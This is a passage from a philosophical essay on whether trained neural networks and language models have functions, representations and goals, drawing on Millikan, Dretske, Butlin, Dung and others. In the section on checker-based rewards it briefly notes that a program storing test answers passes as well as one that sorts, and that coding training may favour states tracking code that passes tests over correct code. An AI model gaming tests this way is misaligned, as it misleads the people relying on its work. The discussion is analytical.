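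*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* presents a more serious challenge. It argues that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human *beliefs*, as people express them in texts and annotations. On this view, the judges' preferences shape the states but don't select for truth. The formula above fits this well, because the only thing it contains about Australia is which answer the judges preferred. If they had all thought Sydney was the capital, the same arithmetic would have favoured "Sydney".

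How much this matters depends on what sort of mistakes judges make. Suppose they prefer the true answer on 900 questions out of 1,000.

- If the other 100 verdicts are random slips, nothing in a question shows that a slip is coming. A model does best by always giving the true answer, which wins approval 900 times.
- If the 100 are misconceptions that all the judges share, a model that always gives the true answer still wins approval 900 times. A model that gives whatever people believe wins it every time.

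When raters' errors are random, the true answer is also the one people generally believe, so the training history doesn't distinguish truth from belief. If they share a misconception, their ratings favour the believed answer over the true one. Human ratings therefore never favour truth over shared belief. Raters who look up the answers will have fewer misconceptions, but they will still pick up any in their sources.

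Schoolchildren learn capitals from teachers who mark answers by their own beliefs, yet nobody thinks the children's beliefs are about their teachers' opinions. A child can later use the belief to plan a journey, which depends on where the city is rather than on what the teacher thinks. To argue the same about a chatbot, one would have to point to similar uses in its training.

Another option is Millikan's derived functions. The developers chose truthful judges to get a truthful model, so training might pass on the function of tracking the truth even where the judges are mistaken. The states would then have a function directed at the world, but the purpose would come from the developers.

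### Whether the link to the world is borrowed

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves real selection and that a causal chain connects the world to the model through text. The paper's objection is that other beings set the standard for that selection. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the animal whose states represent flies also suffers from its mistakes. A language model is judged by beings who have lived in the world, but it receives from them only a number rating a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from these judges.

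Cojocariu's objection combines two complaints. The first is that someone else sets the model's standard of success, but that is also true of sheepdogs. Breeders chose the dogs that herded the way the breeders wanted, and surely something in a sheepdog's brain has the function of tracking sheep. The second is that the model only receives text, whereas the dog sees the sheep. This difference is real, and the objection depends mostly on it. Cojocariu is in effect adding to teleosemantics the condition that selection must take place in direct contact with the things represented.

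Cojocariu supports this with a story about settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. There is no breathable air outside, and the settlers soon use the word "outside" differently. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu takes this to mean that its states track text about a world rather than the world itself. But historical theories of function predict such mistakes. A frog in a room full of pellets keeps snapping at them, and we don't conclude that the state behind the snapping was never for catching prey. The same applies to the model on Mars, which is far from the normal conditions for whatever functions its states have.

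The extra condition may also rule out human thoughts about uranium, which most people have never encountered. Cojocariu could answer that children learn their first words through encounters with things like dogs and fires, and that later words build on those. The disagreement is then about whether some of a speaker's states need direct contact with the world before any of them can be about it. We can't settle this by looking at frogs and bees, because they have always had such contact.

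Wu (2026) raises a more general doubt in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system that already uses its states as guides. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose such a system, but argues that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first came to be organised that way. If Wu is right, we can't use teleosemantics to show that training turned a set of numbers into a system that represents things, because the theory assumes such a system already exists. Wu doesn't claim to have proved that language models lack representations. The paper cites studies in which models made mistakes when familiar wording pointed to the wrong answer, but the main ones date from 2023 and 2024, and models have become much better at reasoning since.

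One reply to Wu is that training starts from random weights and builds up a state's correlations and its influence together, in small steps, so nothing needs to be using the state as a representation already at any stage. Wu could ask when influence becomes use, and there may be no exact moment. But this question is about representation, and a heart has a function even though nothing uses it as a sign of anything. So Wu's argument counts only against the step from having a function to being *about* something, not against the claim that training gives internal states functions.

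### Rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion

Developers also train language models on tasks where the reward depends on a program that checks whether the model succeeded, not on anyone's opinion of the answer. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, tests run on the model's code, or a script checks whether an agent has completed its task.

A model might have to prove or disprove 1,000 mathematical claims, including 100 about which mathematicians share a mistaken belief. If it follows the shared belief, it will fail on those 100, because a sound proof checker accepts no proof of a falsehood. It could in principle succeed on all 1,000 by following the truth. The reward therefore favours truth over belief, which human ratings could never do. States that training shapes this way can't just be for tracking what people think. A critic could say that they are for tracking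 what the checker accepts, but if the checker is sound, that differs very little from tracking which proofs are valid. The larger risk is that the formal statement doesn't quite express the claim people had in mind.

The difference is greater with code. If a sorting program has to pass 20 tests, a program that stores the 20 right answers does as well as one that can sort. Training that rewards passing doesn't favor the program that can sort, so the tests are a proxy for correct code, much as the metal marker was a proxy for pneumonia. Similarly, a script that only looks for a booking in a database doesn't show whether the agent booked the right flight. Rewards like these replace human belief with another proxy, though engineers can improve it by writing more tests.

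They also weaken Cojocariu's objection. People still choose the tasks and write the checkers, but they don't decide the individual verdicts. When code crashes, it crashes on a real computer, and an agent that edits files can get back the results of its edits. The complaint that a model has contact only with text doesn't apply to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, the positions of the robot's own body and sequences of movements. In a 2026 post looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states of such systems last because they help make the world a certain way.

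Training on rewarded tasks gives functions only to states that help with those tasks. A model's success at proofs, for example, is no reason to think that a state correlated with Paris has the function of tracking Paris. A single model may well contain some states whose function is to track word patterns and others whose function is to track how a program will behave. When the reward goes to a model working with tools and an external memory, it can also be unclear whether the function belongs to the model or to the whole system.

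Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents, which don't match human concepts. A model could track features that matter for its reward without using the categories people use. For instance, training on coding tasks might favour a state that tracks some mixture of correct code and code that tends to pass tests, and programmers may have no word for what that state is supposed to detect.

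## Telling goals apart from mere functions

A heart has a function but no goal. When a clot blocks an artery, the heart keeps pumping and does not try other ways to get oxygen to the tissue. A dog that finds the kitchen door shut may scratch at it, whine, or go round through the garden, because each of these might get it to the other side.

Butlin treats goals and functions as related, since each sets a standard of success. Glaciers have neither, because nothing counts as a glacier doing well or badly. Functions belong to parts and features, such as hearts or combinations of weights, while goals belong to whole systems that interact with their surroundings. He argues that goals, like functions, come from a history of learning or selection, but only from a particular kind. He is looking for the minimum that separates agents from everything else, so he doesn't require an agent to have emotions,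 make plans, or have its goal in mind.

### Outputs produced for what they lead to

AlexNet met Dretske's conditions for agency with its "panda" state although it pursues nothing, so Butlin adds a condition about what the learning responds to. On his account, an entity is an agent, and has goals, if and only if:

1. It responds to different inputs with different outputs, at least some of the time, and it does so because of a process that involves learning.
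2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs lead to later inputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

An output has instrumental value if it helps bring about something good later in an episode, such as a game or a conversation.

AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture comes next, so they have no instrumental value. Suppose engineers changed this, so that calling an unclear picture a panda made the next ten pictures easy. Training would still push the network towards the true label every time. The loss compares one answer with one label, so AlexNet could never learn to accept one mistake in return for ten easy pictures.

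DQN, a 2015 system that played Atari games, learned under different conditions, since its moves affected the screens it saw next and nobody told it which move was right. To score well over a whole game, it had to learn which moves lead to screens where points are available.

### How a move that earns nothing gains value

DQN used a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates an error:

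error = R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate, to its old estimate.

In an example game, the player starts next to a coin and a key. Picking up the coin earns 2 points and ends the game. Picking up the key earns no points, but it lets the player open a door, which earns 10 points and ends the game. γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all the estimates start at 0.

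- The first time the system takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the key's value stays at 0. It then opens the door. The error is 10, and the door's value becomes 5.
- The second time, taking the key gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's value becomes 2.25. The door's value rises to 7.5.
- The third time, the key's value becomes 4.5 and the door's 8.75.

With more practice the key's value approaches 9 and the door's approaches 10. The coin's value can never exceed 2, so the key is ahead after the second game. (The system has to try the key before it knows that the key is worth anything, so programmers usually make it choose at random some of the time.)

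The system ends up taking the key *because* of what taking it leads to. If γ were 0, the middle term would vanish, the key's value would stay at 0, and the system would always take the coin. The key's value approaches 10γ, so the system comes to prefer the key only if γ is above 0.2. Calling a method reinforcement learning therefore isn't enough to show that it meets Butlin's criterion.

The criterion also requires the learning process itself to have a function. Q-learning has the function of raising rewards because people designed it to do that. So even a goal that a system learns depends partly on its designers, much as a derived function does.

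### Planners and slot machines

Systems can meet the criterion without passing values backwards as Q-learning does. R-Max learns tables of what each action leads to and how rewarding each situation is, then calculates several steps ahead and starts on the most rewarding sequence. Monte Carlo control plays many complete games, records how much reward followed each action, and then favors the actions with the highest averages. It never represents which situation an action leads to. Butlin counts both systems as agents because what they learn depends on where their actions lead.

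Butlin excludes planners that use a model of the environment supplied by a programmer. A robot programmed to find its way efficiently through one particular maze takes each turn for the sake of later turns, but it doesn't qualify because it learned nothing. This exclusion is harder to accept if a programmer types in the same tables that R-Max would have learned. The planner then looks ahead in the same way and makes the same choices, yet on his account only R-Max has a goal. Butlin's reason is that planners have little autonomy, since the knowledge that guides them came from somebody else. Readers who aren't persuaded by Dretske's similar reason for excluding thermostats probably won't accept this one.

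He also excludes most systems that solve "multi-armed bandit" problems, which are named after slot machines. Such a system has to learn which of several levers with random payouts pays best on average. It learns from reward, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next, so its choices aren't steps towards anything.

That seems right for a program choosing between levers. But Dretske's bird, which pecks a red pellet and immediately gets a pleasant taste, has solved nearly the same kind of problem. Butlin could answer that the bird's way of learning can also handle longer sequences, even though this task didn't require that. The criterion would then apply to the learning method rather than to each task.

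### Which stages of language-model training qualify

In 2022 Butlin concluded that models trained only to predict text aren't agents. During pre-training, the next input comes from the existing text whatever the model predicts, so the model can't learn to pick a word for the sake of later words. When people use the finished model, its words become part of its input and thinking ahead would help, but its training never rewarded choosing words for their effect on later ones. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a forum post, treats agency as a matter of degree and likewise finds no apparent incentive for a text predictor to take steps that span more than one prediction.

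A model can still prepare for later words internally. In most language models, later positions in a text can draw on internal states from earlier ones, and backpropagation adjusts those earlier states to reduce later errors. So some states may have the function of helping with later predictions. But this doesn't give the model a goal in Butlin's sense, because its *outputs* still affect nothing.

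Some translation systems compare several possible sentences before choosing one, which looks more like pursuing a goal. Butlin argues that this isn't enough for agency, because the system's output is the whole sentence, and the system doesn't choose that sentence for its effect on future inputs.

In preference tuning by reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes a reply one token at a time, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward comes at the end. The word "First" at the start of a reply gets no reward by itself, but may lead to a well-organised answer. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides discussing a later paper by Butlin, reports a qualified yes for chatbots trained this way. They are sensitive to instrumental value from token to token, although their training covers one prompt at a time.

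Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question, and judges who see only one reply give a confident guess 0.6 and a clarifying question 0.4. If the conversation continued, the clarifying question would lead to a final answer scoring 0.9, and the guess to one scoring 0.5. Training on single replies favours the guess, while training on whole conversations favours the clarifying question. A model trained only on single replies may have the goal of writing replies that judges like, but this training gives it no goal about what the user does next.

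Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with tools, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The model may run commands, read the results, edit files and run tests hundreds of times before it receives a reward. This training provides two things that Butlin said in 2022 a language system would need: training in which its outputs affect later inputs, and a way to evaluate sequences of outputs.

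Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a repair, each scoring 1 or 0. Four attempts begin by reproducing the fault, and three of these succeed. The other four begin by editing the code, and one succeeds. The average score is 0.5, so a method that compares each attempt with the average gives each success +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The attempts that began by reproducing the fault total +1, and the others total −1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to reproduce the fault first, although that step is not directly rewarded. As in Monte Carlo control, the update needs only the total reward, not a record of why the first step helped.

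The table applies Butlin's criterion to each kind of training on its own.

| Training | Do outputs change later inputs? | What the feedback covers | Does it give the system a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | No | One picture | No |
| Text prediction | No | One token | No |
| One-step choices | No | One choice | Generally not |
| Reinforcement learning on single replies | Within the reply | One reply | Yes, but one limited to the reply |
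| Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools | Throughout the task | The whole task | Yes |

Current models have usually gone through several of these stages. They learn grammar mostly by predicting text, so even if a model has goals, much of its behavior has other causes.

Some methods don't fit neatly in the table. Training a model on its own successful attempts uses the ordinary loss for text prediction, but it seems to meet the criterion, because the outcome of each attempt determines whether it gets into the training set. Direct preference optimisation is harder to classify. It trains a model on pairs of finished answers, so the model's outputs during training don't affect its inputs, yet the method is designed to reach the same result as reinforcement learning from preferences. It would be odd if whether a chatbot has goals depended on which of these two near-equivalent methods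 its developers used.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, another forum post, weighs several reasons for expecting reinforcement learning in particular to produce agents. One is that a reward can train behaviour for which nobody has supplied the right answers, such as a simulated robot's backflip. The post considers this weak evidence, because people with enough time and skill could have supplied them. Another is that a system's present behaviour affects its future training data, which the post also doesn't count as strong evidence. These are good reasons not to predict a system's character from the name of its training method. They are weaker objections to Butlin's account, which is about what makes something a goal, though he would have to explain why that account is useful if it predicted nothing.

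Systems can also learn to get better results later without changing any weights. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a written memory, a list of goals and periodic reflections on events. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected suggestions. Butlin counts these characters as agents because their memories let them learn which actions are useful. He is more confident about Reflexion, a system built to evaluate its own attempts and use the lessons in later ones. In such cases the goal comes from text that someone gave the model, and gradient descent supplied only the ability to pursue it.

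### What makes an outcome reinforcing

Someone can accept that a system has goals and still doubt that it wants anything. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske explains wanting through learning. When a thirsty rat presses a lever and gets water, it becomes more likely to press the lever again. Water has no such effect on a rat that isn't thirsty. So thirst makes water reinforcing, and for Dretske the most basic desires are internal states of this kind. A desire is *for* whatever it makes reinforcing. Other desires come from these combined with beliefs, as when someone wants a bus ticket because they want to get home.

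The theory completes his account of how indicators acquire their functions. The desire determines which results count as successes, so it explains why learning connected the rat's lever-indicating state to pressing rather than to something else.

It's hard to find anything in a network under training that plays the role of thirst. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad. He points out that in a simple case, the reward arrives only after the network has processed its input and produced an output. The training program then updates the weights, but the reward doesn't affect how the network processed that input. A rule in the training program makes 10 points reinforcing, and the network may contain no trace of that rule. If the rule is a desire, it belongs to the network and the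 training program together, and it disappears when training ends.

The game with the key offers a better candidate. On the second attempt, taking the key gained value even though it earned no points. The reinforcement came from the system's own estimate that having the key was worth 5. So a learned value inside the system made an outcome reinforcing, much as a rat may come to work for a sound that has always preceded food. This is at least part of what Dretske asked for. But it covers only intermediate outcomes, because the program still makes the points themselves reinforcing. The learned value also doesn't come and go as thirst does.

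AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, contains a network that evaluates possible future positions and makes moves towards good ones more likely. This happens during play, with no reward and no learning, so the network guides choice as a desire does but needn't reinforce anything. Another candidate is a network trained by algorithm distillation, which reads a record of its previous observations, actions and rewards, so a reward can change what it does next without changing its weights. A language model that reads its test results and tries another approach seems similar. Something inside it must determine which results lead it to repeat an approach and which lead it to abandon one.

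Some philosophers think that even this would fall short of desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man whose mental state makes him turn on every radio he finds, although he sees nothing good about having radios on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce suitable actions, but he seems to have no reason to turn the radios on. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Butlin draws two further conditions from this case. A desire has to feature in practical reasoning, and it has to come about through processes that tend to make a creature's desires fit together. The characters in the simulated town don't meet the second condition because their designers fixed their goals and their reflections never revise those goals.

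A model's stated preferences are poor evidence for or against its having goals. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes experiments in which the prospect of outcomes that models had said they preferred didn't seem to improve their work. The models had room to do better, since addressing a model as a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one improved its essays and grant abstracts.

### Goals without learning

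Many spiders build webs without learning how. Each thread is useful only as part of the finished web, and the web is useful only because of the flies it will catch. If goals require learning, a spider building its first web may have no goals. Butlin says biological cases would be a good test of his proposal, but he leaves the test to others. He thinks it would count in the proposal's favour if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms didn't.

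He could extend the criterion to natural selection, and he sometimes describes goals as arising from "learning or selection". Selection responds to the effects of behaviour over a whole life, since a spider that wastes its silk early leaves fewer offspring. He counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, although it also works from the total reward that followed each action. This weakens an objection he might make, that selection doesn't store information about which action led to what.

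If the account is extended so that selection over whole lives can create goals, it's hard to see why the scarlet gilia has none. Its flowers change colour in midsummer because this helped its ancestors reproduce later in the season. One could require the organism to adjust its behaviour as circumstances change, as a spider does when it repairs a torn web. But then present flexibility would partly replace history, which Butlin used to distinguish goals from mere functions.

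### Whether the system has to represent its goal

The system in the key game has learned to reach the door, but it may not represent the door as worth reaching. Suppose training has given the key a value of 9, the door 10 and the coin 2. Someone then changes the game so that reaching the door earns no reward.

Once its table shows the change, a system like R-Max computes that the key is now useless and takes the coin. The Q-learner fetches the useless key five times before the key's value falls below the coin's. The first time, the door's value falls to 5, but the key's stays at 9 because the system updated it before opening the door. Over the next four games, the key's value falls to 6.75, 4.5, 2.81 and 1.69.

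Psychologists use the same idea to test animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and check whether the rat presses less even before it can learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Dung uses such experiments in *Understanding Artificial Agency* to explain the difference between habitual and goal-directed control. An animal or machine under habitual control learns the values of actions, while one under goal-directed control represents outcomes and their values separately from what its actions lead to, and combines the two when it chooses.

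*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the consequences of one's actions as the essential property of an agent. This seems to count R-Max as an agent but not the Q-learner. Butlin's 2022 paper argues against views of this type. An account based on reasoning at the moment of choice groups AlexNet with DQN, because neither does much of it, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons. I think this reply establishes a real difference between AlexNet and DQN, but not that "goal" is the right word for it.

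Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes forms of agency to accommodate both kinds of system. Systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions can, he thinks, reasonably be said to act for reasons. R-Max would belong in that group, because it represents facts that count in favour of its choice.

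Dung thinks this standard for having reasons is too weak, since looking ahead with a model is just goal-directed control. Parts of the human brain calculate the results of possible movements without the person being able to reflect on the calculation, and we don't normally call what they calculate the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and can also consider its reasons *as* reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether less demanding conditions would also be enough.

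### Agency by degrees

Dung doesn't look for a single line between agents and everything else. He rates systems on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** starts with seeking out certain states across many situations, and reaches a high level with goal-directed control.
- **Autonomy** is acting without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, relying on what one has learned instead of built-in knowledge.
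- **Efficacy** is affecting the world without another's help.
- **Planning** starts with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which Dung takes from Butlin, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons.

A system can rank high on one dimension of agency and low on another. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy but may have all the other dimensions. Dung holds that a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to count as an agent.

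Dung attributes the goal of accurate text prediction to sufficiently complex language models, because doing so best predicts their behaviour. Butlin denies that the same models have goals. They needn't disagree about any fact about the models, since Dung's minimal goals depend on patterns in behaviour and Butlin's depend on how the behaviour came about. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* also defines "wanting" by behaviour, applying it to systems that keep turning back towards a target whatever obstacles they meet. In this sense, an ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but a blender might if it ejected oranges and moved to the pantry to get apples.

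On Dung's account, a plain chatbot lacks autonomy and efficacy because it waits for a prompt and only produces text. A current model working for hours with tools has more of both, since it can change files and run programs without a person doing each step, though someone usually still sets the task. Training on long tasks also gives it at least a minimal ability to plan. Whether it has goal-directed control depends on how it chooses its steps. Researchers could investigate this by changing the value of an outcome partway through a task, as psychologists do with rats.

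A thermostat also seems to have minimal goal-directedness, because it restores the room's temperature after someone opens a window. It has no learned sensitivity to instrumental value, so it still ranks below the trained model on planning. But Dung wants his account to be neutral about where agency comes from, so the thermostat's lack of a learning history doesn't count against its goal-directedness. Butlin's account is more helpful to those who want history to explain why a network has purposes and a thermostat doesn't.

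Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts that treat goals as real internal representations should also ask how well a system's goals fit together. If we attribute goals because of a pattern in behaviour, the behaviour must already be fairly coherent, but a system could have several internally represented goals that undermine one another. A person at a buffet has to make a fairly stable trade-off between food and what friends will think. A coding model might similarly have learned to keep programs short in one kind of task and to add checks for every possible fault in another. Without a stable way of trading these off, it could add the checks in one step and delete them in the next.

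## Copied, frozen and distilled models

If a thing's functions and goals depend on its past, two things that are identical now could have different functions and goals. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a case. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp near Davidson. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the change. Davidson thought Swampman couldn't recognise his friends, because he had never met them. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, focuses more on Swampman's lack of ancestors. His heart pumps, but the pumping of earlier hearts doesn't help explain why he has one.

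A neural network could come about in a similar way, since training starts from random weights and these might happen to be the ones that training would have reached. In the one-weight network, training moved the weight from 0.5 towards 1.5, but the random starting value could have been 1.5. The computer would then have stored the same number and given the same answers without ever correcting an error. This is far too unlikely to expect in larger networks. If each of the 52 numbers in the small example network is stored as 16 random bits, the chance of getting one particular setting is less than one in 10^250. Millikan mentions biologists who object that large molecules such as haemoglobin can't form just by throwing their parts together, but a random-number generator could produce any table of numbers, so a lucky network is clearly possible.

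### What to say about the lucky network

Millikan accepts that an accidental double's organs have no functions, and compares them to fool's gold. In the real world, anything as intricate and well organised as a heart has a history that gives it a function. Good organisation is therefore a reliable sign of function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but it isn't what gives a thing its function. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* reports a similar reply from Papineau, that a theory of this kind has to fit the actual world and not every case we can imagine. Butlin also accepts that a chance replica of an adult wouldn't be an agent straight away.

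Millikan adds an argument about scientific kinds. We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs share ancestors and selection keeps them alike. You and Davidson are alike for the same reason, while Davidson and Swampman are alike because they have the same physical make-up. But no single explanation of this sort explains why you and Swampman are alike, so she thinks human psychology doesn't apply to him. The argument is less persuasive for networks, because we usually want to know what a particular set of weights does. If we test a trained network on 1,000 pictures, we also learn how a network that got the same weights by chance would label them, even if the two differ in function.

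Shea thinks a system can acquire functions after it comes into existence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that, on his view, Swampman's internal states would acquire content once Swampman started interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. Shea imagines two machines assembled by chance. One catches moving objects, while the other always reaches slightly to the side, so the objects bounce off its hand. At first neither machine is making a mistake, because neither is supposed to do anything. Once feedback has reinforced catching, a miss can count as a failure.

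Suppose someone starts training the lucky one-weight network with its weight at 1.5. The output is already right, so the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't move. A wrong output would have changed the weight, so one could argue that feedback has kept it in place and begun to give it a function, even though the file hasn't changed. A defender of historical theories can accept this odd result, since a house can also change owners without physically changing.

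A lucky network is a different case if somebody chose it. If an engineer generates a million random files, tests them all and keeps the best, that file has outlasted the others because of what it did. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* tentatively suggests that Swampman also has this sort of history, because whoever invented the thought experiment picked him from all the useless arrangements of matter that lightning might have produced.

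### Dropping history

Some philosophers would rather say that Swampman's heart has a function from the start. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, discusses two theories that allow this. Timothy Schroeder holds that functions come from regulation, in which a system keeps correcting something until it reaches a target state. Bence Nanay holds that an organ's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the organ did it. Both theories rely on dispositions to explain what internal states represent, and Hundertmark argues that this causes problems.

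A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble even though it won't dissolve in water, because we judge solubility by what sugar does under standard conditions. But a knight in armour isn't vulnerable, because we take the armour into account when we judge vulnerability. Anyone who appeals to dispositions has to decide whether to include such circumstances, and Hundertmark thinks either choice is bad for these theories.

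- If the actual body and surroundings count, internal states lose their content too easily. On Schroeder's theory, a visual state represents something only if the visual system would correct it when it was wrong. A blindfold prevents such corrections, yet people can have visual hallucinations in complete darkness. On Nanay's theory, an animal in a reserve so sheltered that nothing it did affected its fitness would lack the states that guide action, although it plainly acts.
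- If only standard conditions count, the blindfold doesn't matter, but something has to make those conditions standard. The most plausible answer is that they are the conditions in which everything works as designed. For living things, design comes from selection, so the theory depends on history after all.

Millikan raises a related problem about whom Swampman has in mind when he seems to think of Davidson's wife. If it is whoever he is disposed to recognise as her, we have to choose which situations to test him in. She could be wearing a disguise, he could be without his glasses, or they could both be at a magicians' convention. Millikan thinks only a history can determine which of these situations matter.

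Suppose a panda classifier trained on pictures with brightness values from 0 to 1 now receives values from 0 to 255 and calls everything a cow. Given its training history, we can say it is working in the wrong conditions. Without that history, we might define the standard conditions as those in which it does best, but we would first have to know what it is supposed to do. With values from 0 to 255, its numerical outputs might happen to separate indoor pictures from outdoor ones, and if that were its task, these could be the standard conditions.

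Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to base functions on what things of a *type* do, instead of what each individual would do. A diseased heart could then have the function of pumping because other hearts pump. The lucky network could have functions on this basis only if having the same weights as a trained network is enough to make it the same type of thing.

### A copied file

Nearly every model people use is a copy. A company trains one set of weights and sends the file to thousands of computers that weren't used in the training. If a network could have functions only when the learning happened on the same machine, all these copies would be in the same position as the lucky network.

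Millikan's theory avoids this result. The file is a copy in her sense, since its weights depend on the original's. If the company copied the model because it did well in tests, the new file exists partly because of what the original did, which is roughly what she requires for a direct function. A program that saves a backup every hour does so however badly the model performs, so the backup does not meet this requirement. It could still have a derived function, because the backup program has the function of producing a file that can do what the original does.

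Papineau (2002) gives the example of printed versions of Magna Carta, which are alike because they all descend from one original by copying. A page of random letters that happened to match wouldn't belong with them, just as the lucky network doesn't belong with the copies of a trained one. This matters when a copy is faulty. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, points out that a mispronounced word can keep the function of the word it came from, and that a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. Similarly, if a copying error makes a translation model produce gibberish, the damaged copy still has the function of translating but fails to perform it, whereas a random file containing exactly the same numbers isn't failing at anything.

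Butlin says agency belongs to particular running systems, and an action has to result from learning the system has undergone. Taken literally, this would exclude a copy on a new server, and so most trained systems in use, which he surely doesn't intend. The natural reading is that the original's learning explains what the copy does, through the copying.

### A frozen model

Developers often stop changing a model's weights before they release it. Butlin prefers to judge whether a model is an agent by what caused its outputs. Requiring that it still be able to learn would mean that freezing its weights ended its agency. A system that learned to pick up a key because the key led to a rewarding door still picks it up for that reason after developers switch learning off. So on his view, frozen systems keep their goals, and systems in training acquire them gradually, as learning comes to explain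 more of what they do. This is surely the better view, since a person who could no longer form new memories would still go to the kitchen to get food.

Frozen weights are a greater difficulty for modern-history theories, which base a trait's function on recent selection. Schwartz objects in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* that many traits with obvious functions may not have undergone recent selection for them. Once every member of a species has the same version of a trait, there is no variation for selection to act on. The trait may also have lasted because of some effect other than its obvious function. A frozen model's weights don't vary at all, so if "recent" meant the last six months, a translation model would lose its function six months after release, even though it still translated in exactly the same way.

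Schwartz proposes an alternative, the Continuing Usefulness account. As Millikan describes it, a trait's functions are the effects that selection once favoured it for and that it still sometimes has. A frozen model that still translates would keep that function on this account. A model that nobody has run for years might lose its function, though we wouldn't normally say that a spare part loses its function in storage. For a frozen model, it seems simpler to count the last stage of training as recent, however long ago it was, because nothing has changed the weights since.

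### Old circuits in a fine-tuned model

Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, use the human appendix as an example of a vestigial trait. It evolved because it housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose, but it no longer improves our fitness in that way. Fine-tuning could leave vestigial circuits in a network. For example, if developers train a model to translate into French and German, then fine-tune it on German alone, a circuit that chose the gender of French nouns could remain even though it doesn't help the model translate into German.

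If the German examples never activate this circuit, the gradient for the weights leading out of it is zero, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the activity passing through it. Ordinary gradient descent then leaves those weights alone, and the circuit lasts although nothing is selecting for it. Weight decay changes this. If every weight shrinks by 0.1 per cent at each step, an unused weight falls to about 37 per cent of its size after 1,000 steps, so a circuit that keeps its size is probably still doing something useful. (In a short fine-tuning run the decay may be too slight to show this.)

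The circuit might also help with German genders. Millikan argues that a trait serving a new function has probably been selected recently for serving it. If fine-tuning preserves the circuit because it helps with German, then helping with German can count as its new function under a modern-history theory.

The unused French circuit is harder to classify. It has no function under a strict modern-history theory. Under Schwartz's suggestion, it keeps its old function as long as users sometimes ask for French and the circuit still helps. Millikan finds this sensible, but she also thinks we can sometimes say that a trait has a function it hardly ever performs. Her example is a baby's ability to stop breathing and go into a kind of hibernation when dropped into very cold water, which few babies ever need to do. She advises against drawing sharp boundaries where nature has none.

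The choice affects whether we call a wrong French gender a malfunction, but not what the circuit does. A circuit that no longer has a function may still influence the output whenever someone types a French sentence, so developers can't infer from its history that it is harmless.

### A model trained to imitate another

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller and needs less computation to run. It may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probability the teacher assigned to each possible token. Either way, it learns by matching the teacher's outputs, even if the teacher learned by reinforcement.

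Butlin denies that a system trained to mimic an agent in this way is itself an agent. In the key game, the teacher learned to take the key because the key led to a door worth 10 points. The student sees the same situation with the label "key". If the label had been "coin", training would have pushed the student towards the coin, however many points lay behind the door. Butlin's account of goals requires a system's learning to be sensitive to what its actions lead to, and the student's learning wasn't.

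Suppose the student makes the same choice as the teacher in every situation, and the developers freeze both. If the developers remove the reward behind the door, both systems will keep taking the useless key. If they restart reinforcement learning, what each system learns will depend on its current weights, the training method and what happens in its games. If we already know the weights, knowing where they came from doesn't improve our predictions. So when the match is exact, denying that the student has a goal doesn't change what we predict it will choose.

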